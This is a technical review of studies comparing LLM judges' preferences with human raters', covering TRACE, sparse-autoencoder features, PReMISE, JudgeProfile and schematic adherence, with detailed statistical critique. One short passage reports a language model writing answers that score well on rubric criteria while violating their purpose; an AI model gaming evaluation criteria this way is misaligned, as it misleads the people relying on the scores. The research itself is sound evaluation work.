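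GPT-4o generated criteria from up to 90 pairs per setting, in batches of five. Three engineers also reviewed 30 pairs per setting without seeing the original developer's choice, picked the better option and gave their reasons. A language model turned those reasons into further criteria and merged them with GPT-4o's. The final list for each setting has ten criteria. All three lists include clarity and conciseness, although GPT-4o was instructed to avoid obvious dimensions such as these.

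GPT-5.1 then scored every pair on every item, once in each order. When it did not favour the same answer both times, the researchers set the score to 0. They repeated the whole scoring process, and the scores from the two runs had a correlation of 0.905. If every score were +1 or −1 and each run reversed some at random, this correlation would mean that about 2.4% of the scores in each run were wrong. Errors at that rate would lower a weight of 1.0 only to 0.94, so random scoring errors are a minor problem. However, repeating the scoring cannot detect mistakes that GPT-5.1 makes every time, including any that related judges also make.

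The 13 judges include general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, models trained specifically to judge, and reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. The researchers fitted one logistic regression to the developers' choices and one to each judge's verdicts. Each regression included all ten items of a setting together. A gap is the judge's weight on an item minus the developers' weight.

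None of the judges predicted the developers' choices well. The table counts only pairs on which a judge chose the same answer in both orders, and compares the best judge with the majority vote of the three engineers.

| Setting | Best judge | Engineers' majority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 68.1% | 83.3% | 15.2 |
| Edits | 56.1% | 66.7% | 10.6 |
| Chat | 67.4% | 70.0% | 2.6 |

Mittal and colleagues report larger differences, of 12 to 23 points, because they count every verdict that changed with the order as a miss. That is reasonable for someone who plans to ask a judge only once. But with 30 pairs per setting, the engineers' 70.0% for chat has a standard error of about eight points, so the best chat judge may do as well as people when the order doesn't change its verdict.

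### What the judges seem to weight differently

TRACE found 35 significant gaps between an individual judge and the developers: 16 in completion, 13 in chat and 6 in edits. To find the items that judges as a group weight differently from the developers, Mittal and colleagues also pooled the 13 gaps on each item with the Paule–Mandel method, which averages the gaps, gives more influence to the precise ones, and allows the true gap to vary from judge to judge. They counted eight significantly misaligned items across the three settings and focused their discussion on five gaps.

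| Setting | Item | Judges' weight relative to developers' |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Explicitness and clarity | Lower |
| Completion | Functional and logical alignment | Higher |
| Chat | Code explanation and clarity | Higher |
| Chat | Domain-specific detail and technical creativity | Lower |
| Edits | Explicitness and clarity | Lower |

The researchers suggest that judges mainly weigh what can be verified from the code they are shown, such as its logic, while developers also consider how a completion will read in the rest of their file.

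An item may not measure exactly what its name suggests. GPT-5.1 scored the completion that wrote out its starting case, mentioned earlier, higher on explicitness but lower on functional alignment, because it strayed "from the minimal functional pattern". Writing out a starting case does not make code less functional, so the functional alignment item partly measures minimalism. A high weight on this item does not necessarily mean that whether the code works influences judges' choices more than developers' choices.

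The chat result has a similar problem, because the regression includes no measure of length. A high score on the item means that an answer "provides clear, detailed explanations of code", but Mittal and colleagues summarise the result as judges preferring longer code explanations and developers preferring shorter ones. Developers may dislike long explanations, or something else that often accompanies detailed ones.

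Developers put a negative weight on explanation and a positive one on domain-specific detail. A more in-depth answer is likely to score well on both, so the two qualities probably occur together often. As with clarity and brevity earlier, opposite signs on two correlated items can come from sampling error. Mittal and colleagues do not report how strongly the items are correlated, so it is hard to know how much of the chat result is due to sampling error.

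The instructions to judges may also have contributed to the gaps. Judges in every setting had instructions to ignore length, and those in the completion and chat settings also had instructions to consider relevance, accuracy and style. The completion prompt included a further instruction to choose the code that fits the text before and after it. Developers received no such instructions and made their choices while working. A judge that follows its prompt could therefore give more weight to functional alignment than developers do, even if it would not do so with a different prompt.

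TRACE subtracts raw coefficients, so differences in scale can explain some of the gaps, but not the result for code explanation, where the weights have opposite signs.

The treatment of verdicts that change with the order of the completions can also affect the scale of the weights. The accuracy figures imply that GPT-5 chose the same completion in both orders on 86% of pairs. The judge Atla Selene 1 Mini did so on only 30% of the chat pairs, about 150 of 500. The paper doesn't specify whether the regressions include the inconsistent verdicts. Excluding them would mostly remove pairs on which the judge was nearly indifferent, which would raise the judge's weights, just as dropping ties does under Rao and Kupper's model. Developers saw each pair once, so their close calls stay in the data.

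The researchers tested the estimated gaps by adding the most misaligned item to a judge's prompt. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on stable verdicts rose from 62.2% to 65.3% for completions and fell from 53.8% to 53.6% for edits. The larger Atla Selene 1's accuracy on completions fell from 62.0% to 60.2%. These results are weak evidence against the estimated gaps, because naming a criterion doesn't tell a judge how much weight to give it.

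### How many gaps chance would produce

The judge-level results involve 390 comparisons (13 judges, three settings and ten items per setting), with no correction for multiple testing. If no judge differed from developers, a valid test at the 5% level would produce about 20 false gaps.

The actual test is less strict, because it checks only whether the judge's interval excludes the developers' point estimate. If the two estimates were independent, the test would have the 17% false-alarm rate given earlier and produce about 65 false gaps in 390. Judges and developers respond to the same pairs, so their errors are probably correlated, which lowers the number. The false-alarm rate would be the intended 5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 9% at a correlation of one third. A 9% rate would produce 35 false gaps, the same as the number of gaps TRACE found.

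The true correlation is unknown, and some of the 35 gaps may well be real, but the total is not evidence that judges and developers differ. The results are especially weak for edits, where TRACE found six gaps and chance would produce 6.5 even at the intended 5% rate.

The numbers for completion and chat are higher, at 16 and 13. But false gaps tend to cluster, because all 13 comparisons on an item use the same weight from the developers.

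Pooling the judges makes this worse unless the test allows for it. The standard Paule–Mandel method treats the gaps it combines as independent. Suppose every judge has the same true weight as the developers and every weight has a standard error of 0.14. Averaging over 13 judges removes most of the error in the judges' weights but none of the error in the developers' weight, so the pooled gap has a standard error of about 0.15. Assuming independence would give 0.055 instead, and the gap would then appear significant on 46% of items, or about 14 of the 30. If the errors of all the raters, human and model, had a correlation of 0.5 and the calculation ignored it, about nine items would appear significant. The paper does not explain how it computed the standard error of the pooled gap. If it used the standard method, chance alone could have produced the eight significant items.

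Mittal and colleagues also group their items into 16 themes and match 11 of them to established standards of code quality. They report significant misalignment on six of the 11. If a gap for one judge is enough to count, this result is not surprising either. With 13 independent tests at the 5% level, an item has a 49% chance of at least one false gap, and the chance is higher for themes that cover several items.

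The lower weight on explicitness and clarity is the most credible individual finding because it appears in both completion and edits. The developers' choices in these settings come from separate datasets, so a chance error in one set of human weights would not carry over to the other. However, a mistake that GPT-5.1 makes in both settings could still produce the gap in both. Resampling the pairs for developers and judges together, as described earlier, would give a better test of this and every other gap.

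### Keeping only completions accepted in second place

In the completion data, every human verdict is for option B, the second suggestion. Developers may accept the first suggestion without looking at the second, so Mittal and colleagues kept only the cases in which the developer accepted the second.

A regression with a constant cannot estimate any weights when all the verdicts are the same, because the constant alone fits every verdict. The researchers can estimate the weights if they omit the constant, or if they randomly swap the order of the two completions before fitting, so that about half of the accepted completions come first. The paper mentions neither step, nor whether the fits include a penalty. Many standard programs will not fit a logistic regression when all the verdicts are the same, so the researchers probably made some adjustment of this kind.

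Whether the filter distorts the weights depends on why developers favour the first completion. Suppose some developers accept it without reading further, regardless of its quality, and the others compare the two fairly. Removing every case where the first completion was accepted then removes all the careless choices and half of the careful ones, and the remaining cases give the right weights.

The outcome is different if every developer compares the completions but leans towards the first. Let the weight on clarity be 1.0 and the lean also be 1.0. The developer then accepts the second completion 50% of the time when it is the clearer one, but only 11.9% of the time when the first is clearer. If the two situations are equally common, the accepted completion is the clearer one in

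50 / (50 + 11.9) = 80.8%

of the cases that survive the filter. This corresponds to a weight of 1.43. The filter exaggerates the weight because someone who leans towards the first option accepts the second mainly when its advantage is large.

The judges' verdicts did not go through such a filter, so in this second case judges would appear to undervalue whatever developers like. That could explain part of the gap on explicitness and clarity in completion, but it would make judges seem to overvalue functional alignment only if developers disliked it.

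### Features learned from the differences between answers

Movva and colleagues find the criteria with an algorithm instead of prompts. They subtract the embedding of one answer, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, from the embedding of the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list of differences from a few features. They use 32 features, and about four are active in a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when the first answer has more of it and negative when the second does.

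GPT-5 labels each feature by looking at five pairs with high values and writing a short description of what distinguishes the two answers. GPT-5-mini then reads 300 new pairs and marks which answer in each pair fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature if these marks correlate significantly with its values. None of this uses the people's choices, so the procedure does not favour features that happen to fit those choices.

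The descriptions are approximate. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed the test, but the average correlation was 0.33. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough for a description to pass. A weight labeled "uses informal language" therefore applies to something related to informal language. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as starting points and recommend reading examples at several values of a feature.

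To find out which features people prefer, they fit a logistic regression with a constant, the feature and the difference in word count. Controlling for length matters because some features otherwise act as stand-ins for it. Before fitting, they swap the two answers at random, which prevents the problem in TRACE's completion data. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Because each regression contains only one feature besides length, the results are closer to the separate odds ratios of Sun and colleagues than to preference weights.

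For example, in LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the feature for refusing a request lowers the predicted win rate by 31 points, and the feature for cautious, noncommittal wording lowers it by 21. An answer that refuses will often be noncommittal too, so the two figures probably reflect some of the same votes and should not be added together.

### How much the features explain

The researchers measured prediction with the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Across five datasets, the features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a language model fine-tuned on the same choices, so they captured about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. On LMArena the features almost matched the fine-tuned model (0.700 against 0.716). On HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot answers, they reached only 0.587 against 0.789, so the features'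 weights describe only a small part of what affected those choices.

One likely reason for the gap is that an embedding of an answer contains little information about whether the answer is right. Movva and colleagues therefore removed maths, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, so their results cannot show how people weigh correctness against style.

In the Community Alignment dataset, some annotators explained their choices in writing. The method never used these explanations, so they can serve as a check on it. In 5,000 pairs, at least one of the four active features matched the annotator's explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. GPT-5 judged the matches and was fairly generous, as the 33.3% shows, but the difference is large.

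Movva and colleagues also compared their features with the principles found by Inverse Constitutional AI, using each method's ten leading criteria in each of five datasets. With controls for length and the method's other criteria, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When both lists entered one regression, the numbers fell to 34 and 21, so each method had found something the other missed. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering a question directly with specifics, and none of them captured LMArena users' liking for headings and lists.

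The length of the list is partly the researcher's choice. The Community Alignment data gave 24 distinct, well-described criteria with 32 features and 72 with 128 features. The longer lists did not improve prediction on average across all seven datasets, so researchers cannot use predictive accuracy to decide which list is right.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

People liked structured formatting and direct answers to the question in every dataset, but other preferences varied widely between datasets. The next table gives the change in predicted win rate, in percentage points, when an answer has a given feature, with length held constant.

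| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |

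Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the wording of the features differs between datasets. To compare the datasets more fairly, the researchers had GPT-5-mini mark the same set of features in 10,000 random pairs from each, and the reversals remained. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that stressed harms, while Community Alignment annotators disliked it. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, which was the most disliked feature in PRISM.

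Reversals like these may sometimes reflect differences in what people were discussing rather than in their values. PRISM encouraged annotators to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke or a strong opinion is more likely to be unwelcome. A user who asks a silly question on LMArena may want a joke or a strong opinion.

The results also depend on which answers annotators could choose from. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers that reflected diverse values, and those answers differed mostly in content. A regression on PRISM would reveal little about whether its annotators preferred luxury or budget recommendations, however strongly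 they felt, because the answers seldom differed in that way.

The apparent dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment shows that a feature's name can be misleading. Answers that emphasised the environment lost 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one pair, a beginner asked for help building a website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. In another, a user who wanted elegant outfits for a formal event got advice about renting clothes to protect the planet. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant lectures. A regression that included a criterion for relevance might give sustainability a much less negative weight, or even a positive one.

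The result of comparing people with an LLM judge can therefore depend on which people made the choices. A judge that favours refusing dangerous requests would look badly misaligned with LMArena users but well aligned with the HH-RLHF annotators. Movva and colleagues used the features to relabel harmful votes and to fit weights for individual annotators, but they did not compare people with judges.

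### Comparing rubrics by how well they predict

Different methods produce different lists of criteria, so *PReMISE* compares six sources of rubrics on four preference datasets. Four of the sources, including Inverse Constitutional AI, derive criteria from people's choices, and one derives them from a description of the task. The sixth is the paper's own method, in which a language model lists 5 to 15 differences within each pair and an algorithm repeatedly merges those that overlap. For one dataset, merging reduced 3,151 differences to 711, of which 40 had enough support to be candidates for the final 20.

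In the paper's cross-validated regressions, the best rubric, produced by a method called CritiQ, predicted 70% of the choices on average across the four datasets. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reached 71.3% with 23 features fixed in advance. Because the datasets differ, this comparison does not show that a fixed list is better, but it gives no sign that criteria drawn from the data predict choices much better.

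The paper's measure of how evenly the weights are spread is their entropy. Inverse Constitutional AI had the highest value, 0.93. On the usual definition, entropy is 1 when every item has the same weight and close to 0 when one item has nearly all of it:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln K

Here K is the number of items and p_i is the absolute weight of item i as a share of the total.

High entropy values are easy to over-interpret. In the running example, the person's weights of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.93, although correctness has more than half of the total weight. A rubric of 20 items unrelated to people's choices would also score about 0.9, because its weights would be random errors of roughly similar size. Entropy is therefore informative about a rubric only if the rubric's items also predict choices well.

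No source was best on every measure in *PReMISE*. The paper's own discovery method favoured criteria on which answers often differ, whether or not people care about them. For instance, the answers in many pairs may differ in length, even though people choose the longer one only about half the time. The researchers therefore dropped criteria on which the chosen answer did not score higher often enough. Because this selection uses people's choices, they tested the selected rubric on 3,000 other pairs from each dataset. LLM judges given this rubric agreed with people on 68.6% of pairs, up from 65.0%. The best competing rubric reached 68.7%.

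Even a rubric that fits people's choices can be easy to exploit. In another test, a language model wrote answers designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose, and 46.4% succeeded. Rewriting the criteria to close such loopholes reduced the success rate to 36.0%, with little change in agreement between judges. Recorded choices reveal little about this weakness because few of the answers in them were written to exploit a rubric.

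## Studies in which the rater scores the criteria and gives the verdict

When raters score the criteria themselves, researchers can separate what the raters notice from how they weigh it, which is not possible when someone else does the scoring. Suppose a rater prefers the one-line leap-year answer to the longer one. If the rater scores both as equally correct, they have missed the century rule. If they score the longer answer as more correct, they have noticed the rule but decided that brevity matters more.

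A rater who likes an answer may credit it with qualities it lacks (a halo effect), so a score may follow from the verdict instead of explaining it. Raters also differ in how large a difference must be before they report it, so a +1 from a cautious rater may stand for a larger advantage than a +1 from someone who reports every small difference.

### How JudgeProfile collected scores and verdicts

The largest study with this design is JudgeProfile, which Cao and colleagues published in September 2026. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources, including votes from Chatbot Arena, summaries, and benchmark questions with a designated better answer. The 21 judges have between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. Each judge gave an overall verdict on every pair and compared the answers on 87 criteria, from factual accuracy and harmfulness to humour and formality.

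Every criterion comparison was a separate request to the model, so the judge could not see its verdict or its other scores. This probably weakens the halo effect without removing it, because the same overall preference for an answer may affect each comparison. The judges made each comparison with the answers in both orders, which took 182.7 million requests. The score was +1 or −1 if a judge chose the same answer both times, and 0 if it switched answers or gave no clear direction. Judges had to choose the answer with more of a given quality, not the better one, so +1 on verbosity means that answer A is wordier.

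The verdicts had no such check, because each judge gave its verdict only once and in one order. It is therefore unknown which verdicts would have changed in a different order or on a second attempt. This makes it hard to compare agreement on criteria with agreement on verdicts.

The two smallest judges chose whichever answer came second in about 80% of their criterion comparisons. The main analyses therefore use the other 19 judges.

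### Agreement on criteria when the verdicts differ

When two judges picked the same winner, they agreed on 91.9% of the criteria that both had scored consistently, compared with 85.9% when they picked different winners. All 171 pairs of judges agreed more often than the 50% expected from random guessing. Cao and colleagues call this pattern hidden consensus.

The 85.9% agreement rate covers only the criteria that both judges scored consistently. When two judges disagreed on the winner, these made up just 22% of the criteria, or about 19 of 87. The judges agreed on roughly 16 of them and disagreed on 3.

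Dropping the inconsistent scores also raises the agreement rate. Suppose two judges see the same clear difference in 53% of comparisons and guess at random in the rest. With one reading each, they agree 76.5% of the time. If each judge makes every comparison twice and only consistent answers count, all the clear cases remain but only a quarter of the guesses do. Agreement then rises to

(0.53 + 0.47/8) / (0.53 + 0.47/4) = 91%

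although neither judge has become any more perceptive. The study's own figures are very similar. On pairs with usable verdicts and scores, agreement on criteria was 76.5% with one reading and 90.7% after the filter. Agreement on verdicts, which had no filter, was about 77%. With one reading of each, then, the judges agreed no more often on the criteria than on the winner.

The result reverses if a missing or inconsistent score counts as a third possible answer. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is then 0.425 for criteria and 0.491 for verdicts. Without the filter, judges who picked different winners agreed on 69.5% of criterion comparisons with one reading. Their perceptions still overlapped considerably, though less than the 85.9% figure suggests.

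The average also hides large differences between criteria. The next table uses all 21 judges. Importance is the average size of a criterion's weight, scaled so that the average across all 87 criteria is 1. Coverage is the share of pairs with different winners in which both judges gave a consistent score.

| Criterion | Importance | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners | Coverage |
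|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.4 | 92.2% | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Final-answer correctness | 3.9 | 91.9% | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Strategy quality | 3.0 | 91.0% | 68.4% | 21.6% |
| Conciseness | 1.3 | 76.9% | 76.6% | 35.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.2 | 86.9% | 64.2% | 14.8% |
| Verbosity | 0.8 | 93.5% | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Detail level | 0.6 | 94.4% | 92.5% | 44.1% |

Judges agree about which answer is wordier whether or not they pick the same winner, so differences in how they judge length explain little of their disagreement about the winner. But when two judges pick different winners, their agreement on final-answer correctness falls by 26 points, and agreement on factual accuracy falls to 64.2%. Both judges score verbosity consistently more than four times as often as final-answer correctness, so verbosity counts more than four times as much in the overall average.

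Judges who disagree over the winner therefore often also disagree over which answer is right. They may have checked the facts differently and chosen accordingly, or each may have formed an overall preference first and then judged its favourite more accurate. The data fit both explanations, but only the first is a difference in what the judges noticed.

### Different winners without a conflict over criteria

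Cao and colleagues looked for disagreements that differences in what judges notice cannot explain. They selected cases in which two judges both consistently scored at least 20 of the same criteria and agreed on all of them. The judges still picked different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when their scores conflicted on at least one criterion.

Judges with identical priorities can still disagree, so the 14.5% need not come from different priorities. Suppose two people both have the weights of the person in the running example, and both rate answer A as more correct and answer B as clearer and briefer. Each picks A 52.5% of the time, so they disagree in 49.9% of such cases. The judge in that example, whose weights are different, picks A 81.8% of the time and would disagree with either person in 48.4% of cases, slightly less often than the two people disagree with each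 other.

Inconsistency alone could produce the whole figure. If two judges had the same underlying preference in every selected case, and each gave the opposite verdict at random 8% of the time, they would disagree on about 14.7% of cases. A second verdict from each judge on the same cases would have shown how common such reversals are.

The figure also depends on how much agreement the researchers required. The judges disagreed on the winner in 20.8% of conflict-free cases with at least 5 shared scores, and in 7.5% of those with at least 40. Hidden conflicts may explain part of this decline, since judges who share 20 scores can differ on any of the other 67 criteria. The answers in pairs with 40 shared scores may also differ more in quality, which makes the choice easier. Leaving out the two smallest judges lowers the main figure to about 12%.

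### Weights from a judge's own scores

The fitted weights give better evidence about priorities because they are estimated from thousands of verdicts. For each of the 19 judges, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the judge's verdicts from its own 87 scores, with a constant and a light ridge penalty. The regressions predicted 82.2% of the verdicts correctly on average.

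Each judge's weights were reproducible, with split-half reliabilities of 0.911 to 0.986, well above the average correlation of 0.609 between different judges' weights. The reliabilities include the Spearman–Brown correction, which converts a correlation of r between half-samples to 2r/(1 + r) because half-samples give noisier weights than the full sample.

The researchers also ran simulations in which all 19 judges had the same weights. They used each judge's own scores to generate artificial verdicts, then refitted the regressions. The average correlation between judges was 0.944, which is a fairer benchmark than 1 for the observed 0.609. If the logistic model is roughly right, sampling noise and differences in the scores therefore explain only a small part of the gap between 0.609 and 1. For 85 of the 87 criteria, the weights fitted to the real verdicts varied more between judges than those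 in at least 95% of the simulations.

The weights were this reliable only when fitted to the whole collection. A single source often has too few pairs to estimate weights reliably for 87 overlapping criteria. The researchers estimated a reliability ceiling of 0.70 for the weights on RewardBench, which supplied 4,481 pairs, and 0.23 on JudgeBench, which supplied 617. If a team fitted 87 weights to a few hundred of its own verdicts, the weights would mostly reflect noise.

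### Why a shared set of scores matters

Weights estimated from each judge's own scores are hard to compare because the same score may mean different things from different judges. The 19 judges each gave consistent scores on between 27% and 64% of all comparisons. If a judge reports only large differences in correctness, each +1 in its data represents a large advantage, so its estimated weight on correctness will be higher than that of a judge with the same priorities that also reports smaller differences.

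Cao and colleagues therefore refitted every judge's weights using one shared set of scores. For each pair and criterion, the shared score was the direction that most of the 19 judges chose. Every regression had the same inputs, so the weights could differ only because the verdicts did. The average correlation between judges was 0.575, slightly lower than before, and the regressions predicted 82.0% of verdicts, almost as many as before. So differences in how the judges scored the criteria are not the only reason their weights differ.

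However, the shared fit does not isolate priorities, because it has the same problem as using a separate scorer. If two judges care equally about correctness, but one often disagrees with the majority about which answer is more correct and the other shares the majority's view, the first will get a lower weight on correctness. Using each judge's own scores would correctly give them the same weight.

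The fit that uses each judge's own scores accounts for differences in perception, and the fit that uses shared scores accounts for differences in thresholds. The weights vary by about the same amount in both fits, so neither kind of difference is likely to explain all of the variation. The most plausible remaining explanation is that judges have different priorities, though unlisted qualities that affect some judges more than others could also contribute.

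In the shared fit, Gemma-4-31B has a weight of 0.52 on following instructions and 0.33 on final-answer correctness. Gemma-3-27B, an earlier model from the same developer, has a larger weight on empathy than on correctness. Mistral-Small-24B has its largest weight on formatting. These weights look small because an answer that is better on one criterion is usually better on several related ones, and the regression divides the weight among them.

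Differences in weights affect relatively few verdicts. When the researchers replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, the share of verdicts they could predict fell from 82.2% to 79.9%. When they kept the weights and substituted another set of scores, it fell to 73.9%. They warn against using these drops to compare the importance of priorities (the weights) and perception (the scores), because one substitution changes 87 numbers and the other changes millions. The small drop from changing the weights makes sense because, in many pairs, most of the important criteria favour the same answer, and any reasonable weights will pick it. The weights matter more for matching outside labels, where refitting them raised every judge's average accuracy.

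### How much of the verdict the scores explain

If a judge's own scores explain few of its verdicts, the weights are a poor description of how it chooses. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "schematic adherence" for the share of verdicts that the scores explain, and measures it on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. The judge compares each model's answer with one from a baseline model. It rates the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives an overall verdict in the same reply. Each rating has five levels, from one answer being much better to the other being much better.

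Let f_ij be the score on criterion j in judgement i, and o_i the overall verdict. The linear version of the model is

o_i = β_0 + Σ β_j f_ij + ε_i

and the polynomial version adds squares and products of the scores:

o_i = β_0 + Σ β_j f_ij + Σ β_jj f_ij² + Σ_(j<l) β_jl f_ij f_il + ε_i

The fit of each version is

R² = 1 − Σ (o_i − ô_i)² / Σ (o_i − ō)²

where ô_i is the fitted verdict and ō is the average verdict. An R² of 1 means that the scores determine the verdict exactly, and 0 means that they do not help to predict it. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two values. On the same data this is always the polynomial one, apart from ties, because the polynomial model includes the linear model as a special case.

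| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

All four judges are now old. Adding the squares and products raises R² by at most 0.04, so simple interactions between criteria do not explain the low R² values.

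Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges depart from their rubric. A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), treats √(1 − R²) as a bias and limits its effect by compressing the judge's scores and adding random noise. The value of √(1 − R²) is about 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 for the lowest DeepSeek result.

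A judge can follow its instructions perfectly and still produce a low R², so a low R² does not necessarily mean bias. The 2025 prompt included an instruction to consider how to weight the criteria for each task. Suppose a judge bases its verdict entirely on correctness for half the questions and entirely on style for the other half, and the two scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A single regression across all the questions will have a coefficient of 0.5 for each criterion and an R² of 0.5, although the scores fully determine every verdict. Separate regressions for the two kinds of question would each have an R² of 1.

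Failed replies also lower R², because the researchers recorded no preference whenever they could not extract a rating. This happened in 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's judgements without reasoning on the first two sets of models. If 15% of the verdicts became neutral at random, an R² of 1 would fall to about 0.85, so failed extractions alone cannot explain a value near 0.1. R² would fall further if the verdicts also changed at random in other ways, or if there were little real variation in the verdicts for that set of answers.

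JudgeProfile also includes the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, whose own 87 scores predicted 82.4% of its verdicts. With equal numbers of wins for A and B, that accuracy corresponds to an R² of at least 0.42. The set-ups differ in many ways. Cao and colleagues used more criteria, left out ties and unreadable verdicts, and requested every score separately. But the higher R² suggests that the very low value on Arena-Hard Auto is not a fixed property of the model.

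### Factor collapse

Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most of the five criteria, a pattern they call factor collapse. They conclude that the judges fail to distinguish the criteria. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would answers that really are better or worse on every criterion. One of their sets of models includes both GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and an accurate judge would rank GPT-4 higher on correctness, completeness and style.

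A correlation of 0.93 between two scores would make the standard error of each weight 2.7 times as large as if the scores were uncorrelated. A regression fitted to a judge's verdicts can therefore have a high R² even when its estimates of the individual weights are very imprecise.

Such a correlation would also weaken the argument about task-dependent weights. If correctness and style correlated at 0.93 in individual judgements, the judge that switches between them would have an R² of about 0.97. But rankings of models average over hundreds of questions, so criteria can correlate much more closely across models than across single answers. The published correlations therefore do not show which explanation of the low R² is right.

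Averaging also affects another result in the paper. When the researchers regressed the benchmark's final rankings on the criteria, the linear R² was 0.998 and the polynomial R² was 1.000. They take this as a sign that the ranking method hides uncertainty in the judgements. However, each set contains at most 12 models and the polynomial has 21 coefficients, so a perfect fit is guaranteed if each model is one data point.

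### People and judges scoring the same answers

Neither JudgeProfile's main analysis nor schematic adherence includes human raters, but Cao and colleagues ran a small study in which seven people judged 23 pairs and compared each on two or three criteria. On the 21 pairs where the LLM judges had disagreed, the human raters agreed with one another on 57.6% of verdicts and 92.8% of criterion comparisons.

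In one pair that shows this pattern, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. In one answer, the assistant explains that it has no sense of time and offers to help set an alarm, while in the other it just promises to send the reminder. All seven people found the first answer more open about the assistant's limits and the second more direct, but they split three to four on which was better. The 21 judges split ten to eleven. This looks like a real difference in priorities, though some raters may have believed the assistant could keep its promise.

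The study shows that people can agree on the criteria and disagree on the winner, but not how often they do. The researchers chose the pairs and criteria so that the differences would be easy to inspect. The raters also gave their verdicts first, which may have influenced their criterion scores. In the two control pairs, where everyone picked the same winner, agreement on the criteria was lower, at 84.7%. Twenty-three pairs are too few to estimate a useful set of human weights.

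*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. The researchers took 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People and eight LLM judges compared every pair of positions, with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored. They answered five questions about criteria and then gave an overall preference, with ties allowed throughout.

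The researchers used Davidson's model of ties, with a term for presentation order, to estimate how strongly people favoured each position. The table shows which position people favoured on each criterion and whether they also favoured it overall.

| Criterion | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Natural flow | Late in the answer (same as overall) | After the answer (same as overall) |
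| Helpfulness of the rest of the answer | Late in the answer (same as overall) | After the answer (same as overall) |
| Appropriateness | Late in the answer (same as overall) | After the answer (same as overall) |
| Likelihood of clicking | After the answer (different) | After the answer (same as overall) |
| Visibility of the advertisement | Before the answer (different) | Before the answer (different) |

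People's overall preference agreed with the three criteria that describe the reader's experience and went against visibility. These favourites cannot show which of the three mattered most, because all three criteria always point to the same position.

Most judges had a different overall favourite from people. Seven of the eight preferred the advertisement after the answer, with or without a label, and the eighth, Mistral-Large-3, preferred it there only when it was labelled. Greater consistency could make a judge's preferences more extreme than people's, but it could not change which position the judge favoured.

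The criterion answers suggest that the judges also perceive the advertisements differently from people. The next table shows averages over the eight judges for the labelled advertisements. The last column shows how often a judge's answer changed when the two versions swapped places.

| Question | Judge matched the person | Judges matched one another | Changed after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural flow | 53.7% | 72.2% | 26.4% |
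| Visibility | 49.1% | 76.5% | 22.0% |
| Helpfulness | 38.4% | 50.7% | 31.4% |
| Likelihood of clicking | 37.4% | 46.5% | 41.7% |
| Appropriateness | 47.9% | 70.8% | 26.8% |
| Overall preference | 52.4% | 73.3% | 25.3% |

These results show little sign of hidden consensus. Judges matched people about as often on the overall preference as on natural flow, and less often on each of the other criteria. They also agreed with one another more often on the overall preference than on four of the five criteria. This is consistent with JudgeProfile's results before the filter, where agreement on criteria was no higher than agreement on verdicts.

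The judges' low agreement with people partly reflects inconsistency in the human answers. The dataset has only one human answer to each question about each pair, so Ai and colleagues could not measure how often two people would agree. But the judges agreed with one another on visibility 76.5% of the time and with people only 49.1% of the time, so they may share a view of what is noticeable that differs from people's.

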